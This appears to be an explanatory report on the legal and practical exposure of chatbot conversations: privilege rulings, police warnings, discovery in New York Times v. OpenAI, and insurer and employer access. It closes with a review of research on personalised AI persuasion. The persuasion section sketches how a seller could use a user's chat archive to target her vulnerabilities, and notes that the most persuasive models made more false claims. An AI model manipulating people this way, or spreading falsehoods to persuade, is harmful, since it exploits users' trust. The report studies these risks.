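Even when police have a warrant to search for evidence, privilege can prevent them from using what they find, such as a client's confidential discussions with a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) considered whether privilege extends to conversations with a chatbot. He believed he was the first judge in the country to answer that question for someone under criminal investigation.

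Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude after learning that he was a target of the investigation. On his own initiative, he produced about 31 documents that included possible defence strategies, and later gave them to his lawyers. FBI agents seized the documents when they searched his home with a warrant, so the case did not test what the government can demand from Anthropic.

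Rakoff ruled that the documents were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner could not expect confidentiality. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on his text and disclose it to others, including government authorities. Heppner had not been consulting his lawyers when he wrote the documents, and sending them to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff also denied them protection under the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit, because Heppner's lawyers had neither written nor requested them. He left open whether the result might differ if a lawyer had told the client to use Claude.

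In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan had recently reached the opposite result on work product, protecting the ChatGPT exchanges of a woman who was representing herself in a civil case. National Law Review's *When AI Becomes the Third Party* explains that the court regarded ChatGPT as a tool. Work product generally loses its protection only when sharing it puts it in an opponent's hands or makes that much more likely, and typing into ChatGPT did neither. Heppner had lawyers and the Michigan plaintiff did not, which may matter. Neither court created a general privilege for what people tell an AI.

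Supporters of such a privilege point to what people confide in chatbots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for stronger privacy protection for AI conversations, which lack the legal protection given to talks with doctors or therapists. EFF, a digital rights group, gives the example of a person asking how to escape an abusive relationship, and argues that people would hold back from seeking help without privacy. EFF makes this argument for a warrant requirement, but it is also the classic argument for privilege. In 1996 the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy largely because patients who fear disclosure may not speak openly. Someone who confides in a chatbot because they cannot afford a therapist has much the same reason to want protection.

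The main objection to a privilege for chatbot conversations is that they lack the kind of relationship a privilege protects. Rakoff cites the law professor Ira Robbins, who argues that every recognised privilege depends on trust between people, such as a client's trust in a licensed professional who owes duties and can face discipline. A chatbot owes no such duties, and its maker may use the conversation to improve a product. A privilege also keeps relevant evidence out of court. In a prosecution over a destructive California fire, the government cites the defendant's question to ChatGPT about whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. A broad privilege might exclude that question, even though he had not consulted a professional.

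People also use chatbots for everything from recipes to grief, so a privilege covering all those conversations would be far wider than the one for therapy. A privilege limited to services that offer health or legal help seems easier to defend, provided those services accept duties of confidentiality and stop using the conversations for training. Courts could protect conversations with chatbots supervised by a lawyer or therapist, and this would require less change to existing law. For all other conversations, a strict warrant rule would let investigators obtain evidence of serious crimes but stop them from searching on a hunch.

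Who controls the privilege would also affect accountability. Patients can waive the psychotherapy privilege. If users controlled an AI privilege in the same way, Marta could give her transcripts to the regulator while keeping them from a prosecutor. If the company could invoke it too, it could cite her privacy to withhold evidence about its own product.

### When a company warns the police

The Stored Communications Act allows companies to disclose conversations in an emergency but doesn't require them to. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. It has no comparable general duty to report threats of violence, so companies set their own thresholds for reporting them.

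OpenAI's threshold for alerting the police drew severe criticism after the Tumbler Ridge shooting of 10 February 2026. Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before taking her own life. OpenAI had closed her account about eight months earlier without alerting the police. Survivors, witnesses and the province are now suing OpenAI and Altman.

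The known facts make a fairly strong case for a warning. OpenAI had already flagged the account and judged its content serious enough to close it. Police may know things that a company does not, such as whether someone has access to guns or a history of threats, which can make a worrying conversation much more alarming. Closing the account kept her off the service only until she opened another, and it did not alert anyone near her.

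OpenAI also has reason to be cautious. Many people write about violence because they are angry, frightened or working on a novel. Suppose, with invented rates, that one in a million of 800 million users is planning an attack, and that a filter catches 90% of these 800 people but wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. It would flag 720 people correctly and about 80,000 wrongly, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. Staff could dismiss most of the false flags, but only by reading those people's conversations. Each mistaken referral could bring armed officers to the home of someone in distress, and people who feared this might stop confiding violent thoughts that a good reply could defuse.

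That calculation concerns whom to flag, so it is a weaker defence once a company has examined an account and closed it. OpenAI's position looks different in the suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A legal duty that applied only when a company had reviewed an account would distinguish the two cases, but it would also give companies a reason to review fewer accounts.

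Therapists face a version of this problem, and the law gives them a privilege to keep conversations confidential along with a responsibility to protect others. Since a 1976 ruling, California therapists who conclude that a patient poses a serious threat to another person have had to take reasonable steps to protect the potential victim. AI companies that want the same confidentiality for their users' conversations will find it hard to argue that they should not share that duty.

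### Intelligence agencies and other countries

Intelligence agencies work under different rules from the police. The FBI can use a national security letter, which does not need a judge's approval, to obtain certain account records from a communications company, but not the content of messages. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a temporary power that Congress has repeatedly renewed, lets the government compel US providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad for intelligence purposes. A special court approves the procedures each year, but not each target.

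When used on email, this power also collects messages from Americans who write to a target. A chatbot conversation usually has only one human participant, so fewer Americans' own words would end up in the files. A foreigner's chats could still contain a great deal about American friends or relatives. Despite the US warrant rule, an agency with a foreign-intelligence purpose may not need a warrant to read what users in other countries told an American chatbot.

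In the European Union, police generally need approval from a court or an independent body before searching a phone, except in urgent cases. The EU's Court of Justice set this rule in October 2024, in a case about a man in Austria who had received a package of cannabis. The court allowed such searches for less serious crimes too, as long as each search is proportionate.

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state send orders for company-held data directly to a provider's representative in another. A judge or court must issue or approve any order for the content of communications, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Providers normally have ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The Regulation covers services that store data for their users if storage is a defining part of the service.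 A chatbot that keeps a searchable history plausibly qualifies, though a company could contest this. National security remains largely a matter for each member state, so the powers of intelligence agencies differ across the EU.

The American rules have no direct counterpart to the three-year threshold, and police can sometimes get a warrant for a minor offence. But the Regulation lets police obtain data across borders faster, and a provider with eight hours to respond has little time to notice that an order is too broad.

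The state faces far fewer obstacles in China. The National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and the cybersecurity law requires network operators to assist the police and state security agencies. Chinese law sets approval procedures for obtaining data, but the police generally authorise their own searches, without an independent judge. Companies cannot realistically refuse a request, and users may never learn of it.

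These powers can reach people who never chose a Chinese service, such as customers of the American hosting companies that HD Moore caught passing prompts to a Chinese laboratory. His experiment did not show that the Chinese government read any of those prompts. But once a copy is in China, American and European safeguards no longer limit who can demand it.

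## How insurers, employers and opponents in lawsuits could use the conversations

Before a US civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Nobody has to suspect a crime, and a judge usually gets involved only if the two sides disagree. Lawyers have already obtained millions of ChatGPT conversations through discovery in a copyright case that did not involve the people who wrote them.

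### New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT, and other publishers later brought similar suits. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and the best evidence was in users' conversations. In January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI keep the conversations that contained their work. OpenAI replied that it had no way to identify them.

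On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the order applied even where users had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall were especially likely to delete the evidence. When OpenAI asked Wang to narrow the order, she refused because she thought it too early to weigh the burden against the need. A few users tried to intervene, but the court turned them away because they were not parties to the case.

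In October 2025 the two sides agreed to end the duty as of 26 September. According to Maatman and colleagues, OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving data from certain listed accounts. OpenAI could therefore still have a copy of a chat that an American deleted that summer, but probably not of one that a German deleted.

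The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and OpenAI had offered 20 million, as The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports. OpenAI drew the sample at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and education accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed.

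OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave only about 2,000 relevant ones. But the publishers' experts wanted to measure how often people ask ChatGPT about news, and to calculate that rate they also needed the conversations that were not about news. OpenAI could have supplied the total number of conversations instead, but the publishers would then have had to trust its search to find every match. Wang also considered the logs relevant to OpenAI's own accusation that the Times had manipulated evidence.

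OpenAI told the court that nobody would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order, which limits who can see evidence and how they can use it. Wang answered that removing identifying details and the protective order in this case were enough to protect users' privacy. Only the publishers' lawyers and experts could see the logs. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, 2025) that he could not imagine those lawyers trying to identify users. He added that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data.

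Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretaps, but Stein found that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people who had been wiretapped, because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which keeps them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. His first reason resembles the third-party doctrine in criminal law, and it means that a company's decision to store conversations can be used as an argument for disclosing them.

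Kriger is probably right about the lawyers, but every firm and expert with a copy is another target for thieves. The sampling did more to protect users. Mondaq reports that OpenAI had preserved tens of billions of logs. Suppose the sample came from 40 billion conversations, so that each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection. Someone with 500 conversations would have had about a 22% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, but only about a 1 in 460 chance of appearing three or more times. A stranger reading the sample would see isolated exchanges from millions of people and very few long histories.

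### What happened to the logs

OpenAI first delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, before Stein had ruled on its objection. According to the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. At a hearing in January, Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less redacted version a week later, but the publishers complain that it still hides some of their names and web addresses, which their experts needed to search for.

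Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that the company kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order and had to replace about 10% of the sample because of deletions and a processing error, though the numbers they itemise add up to a little under 9%. They also allege that OpenAI had held a separate set of 78 million conversations, with personal details already removed, since June 2023, while telling the court that preparing 20 million would be slow and expensive.

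An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August the company denied in court that it had violated the preservation order or misrepresented what it could search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). The sanctions request was still pending in early September. If the publishers are right about the 78 million, OpenAI's objections about cost were much weaker than the court knew.

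OpenAI now relies on the logs it tried to withhold. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations. The experts for the Times and the Daily News group found a similar rate, equivalent to about 22 cases. These counts exclude summaries. The publishers also argue that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web, and they want the court to bar OpenAI from using it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, as of 2 November 2026, the court had not ruled on whether the copying was lawful.

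There is no public report of anyone identifying a user from these logs. The case shows that a lawsuit between two companies can override users' choice to delete their conversations, but the people reading the logs were not interested in any particular user.

### Requests aimed at one person

An opponent in an ordinary lawsuit does have an interest in reading the other side's chatbot conversations. Courts have generally read the Stored Communications Act as barring private litigants from subpoenaing the content of messages from the company that stores them, so the opponent usually demands the messages from the person who wrote them, who can download their own history. If more judges decide that the Act does not cover chatbots, as one did in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, opponents may also be able to subpoena the company.

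The subject of a lawsuit affects what the opponent can demand. In *EEOC v. Simply Storage Management* (2010), a sexual-harassment case in Indiana, two women said that the harassment had harmed their mental health. The court ordered them to produce social-media posts and messages that related to any emotion, feeling or mental state, because these could help show how badly they had suffered and why. A similar order for a companion app would cover nearly all of a user's conversations.

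Suppose Marta sues the supplement seller and claims compensation for distress. The seller could ask for what she told her companion app about her moods, her marriage and her sister, to argue that the separation caused the distress. A judge could limit the request to certain months or subjects, and her own lawyer would normally review the history first. But the seller would still receive long, connected passages with her name on them, and would have every reason to look for the most damaging ones. She could avoid much of this by dropping the claim for distress. People with the most intimate histories therefore have a reason not to sue, including over harm a chatbot caused them.

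### How a conversation could reach an insurer

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an insurer using someone's chatbot conversations to set a price or refuse a claim. But insurers have ways to get these conversations, and they have used comparable records before.

The simplest way for an insurer to get the conversations is to ask applicants for consent. People who apply for life or disability insurance in the US usually sign a form that lets the insurer collect medical records, prescription histories and reports from other companies. These forms were written with doctors and pharmacies in mind, but a broad one might also cover a health chatbot, and an insurer could write a new one that does. Applicants can refuse to sign, but they may then have to go without the policy.

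An insurer has a stronger reason to look at someone's conversations when it disputes their claim. In 2009 Nathalie Blanchard, a Quebec woman on long-term sick leave for depression, lost her disability payments from the insurer Manulife. She said the company had cited Facebook photographs of her at a beach and at a bar as evidence that she could work. Manulife said it would not end a valid claim solely because of what it found on such sites. A photograph of someone smiling is poor evidence about depression. A chat history would be better evidence, but it could mislead in the same way if a claims handler selected only the cheerful conversations. If the dispute went to court, the insurer could request the chat history through discovery.

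Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, could supply an insurer with data about a person without that person's involvement. For a Duke University report published in 2023, Joanne Kim asked 37 brokers for data on people's mental health. Eleven were willing and able to sell it, including information on who had depression or anxiety. Her report does not show that insurers bought such data or that any of it came from chatbots.

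A company can share such information even after promising to protect it. In 2023, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had given Facebook, Snapchat and other companies users' email addresses and information from its intake questionnaire to target advertisements. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC did not allege that BetterHelp had shared what people said in therapy or that an insurer had received anything. But the fact that someone had signed up for counselling was itself sensitive, and a companion app's customer list could be revealing in the same way.

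An insurer may not need the conversations if it can buy a score computed from them. Credit-reporting companies already sell life insurers scores that use a person's credit history to estimate their risk of death. No company is publicly known to sell insurers a health score based on chatbot conversations, but such a business would work in much the same way.

### Workplace accounts and personal accounts

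When an employer provides a chatbot, the employer is the AI company's customer. Business versions of the main chatbots commonly let an administrator set how long conversations are kept and search or export them for legal and security reasons. An employee who deletes a chat may not be deleting the employer's copy. In the copyright case, according to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI said it did not have possession, custody or control of its enterprise customers' logs. An employee who asks a work chatbot how to tell a manager about a miscarriage may therefore be creating a record that the employer can read.

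Employers normally cannot see a personal chatbot account that an employee uses on their own phone. Using the same account on a work laptop is riskier, because the employer's security software may record the screen or check what employees paste into websites. More than half of US states restrict employers from demanding passwords to personal online accounts, but some of these laws were written for social media, and it is unclear whether they cover chatbots.

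The best-known workplace incidents involve company secrets. Samsung restricted chatbots in 2023 after engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. No one appears to have publicly documented a dismissal based on something intimate that an employee told a chatbot, but employees often settle such disputes privately or never learn why they lost a job.

The nearest precedent is a case about workplace instant messages. Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in Romania, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the employer recorded his messages for about a week and confronted him with 45 pages of transcript, which included messages to his brother and his fiancée about his health and sex life. It dismissed him for using company equipment for personal purposes. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania had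 failed to protect his privacy, because its courts had not properly examined whether he had been warned that the employer might read his messages, or whether the employer could have used less intrusive means. Under the ruling, employers in Europe can still monitor chats, but they need a legitimate reason and should tell employees beforehand.

### Which laws apply, and where they stop

| Law | What it does | Where it stops |
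|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (US health privacy) | Restricts how healthcare providers, health plans and their contractors use patient records | Most consumer chatbots and companion apps are none of these |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Regulates companies that compile reports on people for insurance, hiring or credit. People can see and dispute a report, and must be told if it counted against them | Does not treat a company's own records of its dealings with a person as such a report |
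| Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (US) | Bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information, including family medical history | Does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Bars most employers from discriminating over a disability, even one they wrongly believe a person has | Lets insurers classify risks if state law allows it and they are not using this to evade the Act |
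| GDPR (EU) | Prohibits the use of health data without explicit consent or another specific ground, and limits fully automated decisions | Explicit consent can permit the use, and there is an exception for legal claims |
| AI Act (EU) | Since February 2025, bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to biometric data, such as a face or voice |

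Under the American laws, protection depends mainly on who holds the information and what decision they make with it. The same sentence about depression has strong protection in a therapist's notes and much less in a companion app. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is closer to the European approach. It covers health information that a company infers from other data, and requires a separate signed authorisation before anyone sells it.

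The AI Act bans employers in the EU from using software to judge from employees' voices whether they are sad, but it does not ban software that reads their typed messages, including those to chatbots, for the same purpose. The GDPR would still apply, and employers could seldom rely on employees' consent, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer.

The Americans with Disabilities Act is unusually helpful to someone with a false profile. If an employer rejects an applicant because a program wrongly labelled her depressed, she can sue even though she has no disability, but only if she finds out about the label.

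### A depression score and a disability policy

Suppose Marta applies for insurance that would replace her income if she became too ill to work. She truthfully states that no doctor has treated her for depression. The insurer buys a score from a broker that has obtained her companion-app conversations, perhaps from a company that took over the app after a bankruptcy. The broker uses the classifier from the earlier screening example, which is right about only 30% of the people it flags. It wrongly flags Marta as depressed.

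With invented prices, assume that a year's cover costs the insurer an average of $600 for a person without depression and $1,500 for a person with it. If 5% of customers have depression and the insurer cannot tell them apart, it must charge everyone about $645 to cover its costs. With the score it can divide them:

- People it flags cost an average of $867, because about 30% of them have depression.
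- People it does not flag cost an average of $610, because only about 1% of them do.

Marta's price rises by $222, or about a third, although her own expected cost is still $600. Competition makes this worse, because a rival that charged everyone $645 without using the score would lose unflagged customers to the insurer offering $610. The rival would attract flagged customers and lose an average of $222 on each.

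In practice the advantage would be smaller. Insurers already ask applicants about depression and check their prescriptions, so a score would add little about people with a diagnosis. It would add most about people without one, like Marta, but its accuracy for them would be hard to check.

In the US, HIPAA would probably not help her, because neither the app nor the broker is a healthcare provider or its contractor. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act does not cover disability insurance. The Americans with Disabilities Act leaves room for insurers to classify risks, and state laws against unfair discrimination generally allow price differences that reflect expected costs. The insurer could defend itself with the arithmetic above.

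The Fair Credit Reporting Act is her best protection. A broker that sells scores for insurance decisions is probably covered, and it would need her consent to include medical information. The insurer would have to tell her that the report had raised her premium, and she could ask to see the report and dispute it. But the broker might answer that the score is only a probability, and that 30% is correct for people who write as she does. If the insurer had computed the score from conversations with its own wellness chatbot, the Act would probably not apply, and nobody would have to send her that notice.

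In the EU, the insurer would need a legal ground, such as Marta's explicit consent, to use the score, because the GDPR's protection of health data also covers information that reveals a person's health indirectly. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. Marta could therefore challenge the broker as well as the insurer, and ask for a human to review the decision.

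Her conversations could matter again if she later developed depression and made a claim on the policy she had been overpaying for. The insurer might argue that she had hidden existing depression when she applied. If she sued for payment in the US, the insurer could ask for her companion-app history from the months before her application and use a few despairing late-night messages from her separation to contest the policy.

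## Whether conversation records make persuasion stronger

An insurer or an opposing lawyer reads a person's conversations to make a decision about them. Someone who wants to influence that person has a harder job, because the conversations are only useful if they help to change what the person believes or does. If a supplement seller obtained Marta's companion-app history, the work would run like this:

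1. Infer a trait or a vulnerability, such as loneliness since the separation or distrust of her doctor.
2. Choose a message that suits it, a messenger she is likely to believe and a moment when she is receptive, perhaps two in the morning.
3. Deliver the message.
4. Observe whether she ignores it, argues or buys.
5. Adjust the next message and repeat.

This is personalised persuasion, which means adapting a message to what the sender knows about its recipient. The archive could help with the first two steps, and her responses would add to it. Most experiments test only the choice of message and usually give the persuader a few survey answers instead of a conversation history.

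To find out what conversation records add, researchers have to compare the same persuader with and without access to them. Chatbots can change people's minds without any prior knowledge of them, so comparing a chatbot that has the records with a human persuader, or with no persuasion at all, doesn't show whether the records made a difference.

### Debates with GPT-4

The most widely cited figure on personalised AI persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated a social or political question for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4, each arguing a randomly assigned side. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the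 debate.

GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with human opponents who had no such information. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance means odds of 1, which an 81.2% increase turns into 1.812, and the new chance is

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64%

If half of the participants reached a given level of agreement after debating a human, about 64% would reach it after debating personalised GPT-4. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 72%.

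This comparison changes two things, because GPT-4 both replaces the human and receives the personal details. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The odds were 48.7% higher for GPT-4 with the details than without them, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance to about 60%, but the interval runs from a slight decrease to more than a doubling of the odds.

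The original article reported a statistically significant difference between the two versions of GPT-4. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and they now write that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation adds an advantage. Only 150 people debated each version, so the study could easily have missed a real but modest benefit.

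Other researchers have also misread the main result. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents the 81.2% figure as the advantage of a personalised persuader over one without personal data, and cites it as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

The wider research comparing AI with human persuaders provides little evidence on whether conversation records make persuasion stronger. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Of the seven, only the debate study used personalisation. In a later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, the strategy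 that had worked best in earlier work.

### Political conversations with 19 models

That earlier work is the largest test of what personal information adds to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They measured how far the conversations shifted participants' views on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

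They personalised the models in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the participant's initial attitude score and written explanation of it. They also trained models on earlier conversations paired with this information and nine demographic and political details. In the third, a second model used all this information to choose the reply most likely to persuade the participant.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments. A model with only a basic instruction to be persuasive moved people by 8.34 points, so personalisation made it about 5% more effective. Other changes mostly had larger effects:

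| Change to the persuader | Average extra movement, in points |
|---|---|
| Add personal information | 0.43 |
| Choose replies with a model trained to predict persuasion, commercial models | 0.63 |
| The same, open models | 2.32 |
| Train on ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Tell the model to persuade with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Hold a conversation instead of showing one written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

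The paper's conclusion that training matters much more than personalisation therefore fits the open models better than the commercial ones. The most persuasive versions also tended to make more false claims. A company or campaign that wanted to mislead people could gain more from a chatbot that cites plenty of dubious evidence than from buying their chat histories.

The effect may be small partly because a conversation is already personal. If Marta tells a chatbot why she distrusts her doctor, the chatbot can respond to that reason without a file on her. A file is more useful for things she wouldn't mention, or for a message that has to persuade her without a conversation.

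A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial persuasive effect remained. If 40% of the effect survived each month, the total would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation for someone who had one such conversation a month, and at about five times for someone who had one a week. These estimates assume that the effect keeps fading at the same rate and that repetition doesn't weaken it, but the experiment tested neither assumption.

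### Charity appeals and advertisements

Written messages can't adapt to a reader's replies, so personal data might matter more there than in conversation. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested this in two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants. Each person read six social-media posts for cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a reader with the opposite characteristics.

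In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, they raised 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts, but the second replaced the academics who had written the human posts with new writers, who tailored posts to people like themselves. The new writers might explain the different result, but the results don't show that personalisation worked better for human writers than for GPT-4.5.

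Wrong personalisation had a clearer effect, though mainly when GPT-4.5 had written the post. In both experiments, people rated its mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones, and its correctly matched posts as no more persuasive than generic ones. Mismatching did not detectably lower the ratings of posts by human writers.

This gives errors in a profile a price. If a correct guess adds *g* to a message's effect and a wrong guess takes away *l*, personalising is worthwhile only when the share of correct guesses is above

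*l* / (*g* + *l*)

If a wrong guess reduces persuasion twice as much as a correct guess increases it, the profile has to be right more than two thirds of the time for tailoring to help on average. The model in Zaman and Garimella's study put only about a third of people Marta's age in the right age bracket. An ordinary mistake would probably reduce persuasion less than the mistakes in this experiment, where the mismatched posts were wrong about all four characteristics.

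Results for personality are similarly mixed. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites four studies by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT's messages worked better when they matched the recipient's psychological profile. In the paper's first experiment, 400 people compared advertisements written for readers high in openness or neuroticism. They chose the AI's version over a human expert's 51.1% of the time, so neither had a clear advantage. In a second experiment with 800 people, the advertisements used general techniques such as appeals to authority or popularity, and people chose the AI's version 59.1% of the time. These experiments compared AI with human writers, so they can't measure how much tailoring contributed.

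### Finding the right argument in a real history

*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses people's past writing to predict which comments will change their minds. It studies Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and mark the comments that persuade them. For each opinion, the researchers collected an average of 784 of the user's earlier posts and comments. They trained one model to find the relevant passages and another to turn them into a short profile, which a third model used to predict whether a particular comment would succeed.

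With Llama 3.3 70B as the predictor, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.33 without a profile to 0.47 with one. The model's ranking of comments improved less. It ranked a comment that changed someone's mind above one that didn't 65% of the time without the profile and 68% of the time with it, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o mini's F1 score rose only from 0.25 to 0.28, and its ranking became slightly worse.

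The effect of the history depended heavily on how the system used it. Three existing methods of summarising a user's past writing reduced GPT-4o mini's F1 score to about 0.1, well below its score with no history. A seller who summarised two years of Marta's conversations badly might therefore do worse than one who had no record of them, because most of the text would be irrelevant to the sale.

This experiment comes closest to the supplement seller's first two steps, but it did not include delivery. The system only judged comments that other people had already written for readers who had asked for counterarguments. Choosing a slightly better comment from a list is also easier than writing one that changes the mind of someone who did not ask for it.

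### The messenger and the moment

A good argument can fail if the recipient distrusts its source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their political party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. Personal information added only 5% in the British experiments, though the two figures come from different tasks. This difference suggests that an archive could be useful for learning whom someone trusts. Marta's archive would show that she listens to her companion app and no longer to her doctor.

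Choosing the right moment to persuade someone requires information about how they feel at the time. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave 24 people a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In two of these conversations, the chatbot received the measurements, either secretly or openly, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

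Before participants knew about the measurements, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all conversations in which participants started with a clear opinion, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the measurements and 12 of 46 without. After the researchers told participants about the measurements, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear sign that the measurements had less effect on their opinions. Knowing that a chatbot adapts to them may therefore make people more critical of it without making them harder to influence.

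These are large effects, but 24 people is a very small sample. The chatbot that received the measurements also had extra instructions about tone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the measurements from the effect of the instructions. That chatbot asked fewer questions, and its more assertive style alone may have made it more persuasive. The measurements were also live signals, which a text archive doesn't contain.

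### Learning from the response

A persuader who talks to someone repeatedly can learn what works on that person. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations in one group, a profile drawn from a long survey in another, and no information about the person in the third. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops such systems. They tested personal advice, not political persuasion, and the chatbot had no hidden goal.

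Over the five days, participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful. Memory and the survey profile made no detectable difference, so repeated conversation explained more of the change than personalisation did. Marta's habit of talking to her companion app every evening may likewise have mattered more than anything the app had saved about her.

After the first day, people in both personalised groups said they were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people in the group without personalisation. The memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so its instructions to be personal probably put people off. Willingness rose in every group over the following days, and fastest in the group with the survey profile.

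Memory may have encouraged people to reveal more. The number of personal details they shared rose faster from day to day when the chatbot had memory, although their own ratings of how much they had disclosed did not differ. If this continued for months, the company would collect a more detailed archive even if the chatbot never became more persuasive. In an exploratory result from a separate task, people in the memory group may also have accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions, but they accepted no more of its impossible ones.

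*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) also examined repeated exposure, using messages that encouraged physical activity. Matching a message to someone's personality made no difference to how they rated that message, but people's overall view of the system varied with how many matched messages they had received. These results are based on opinions, so they don't show whether anyone exercised more.

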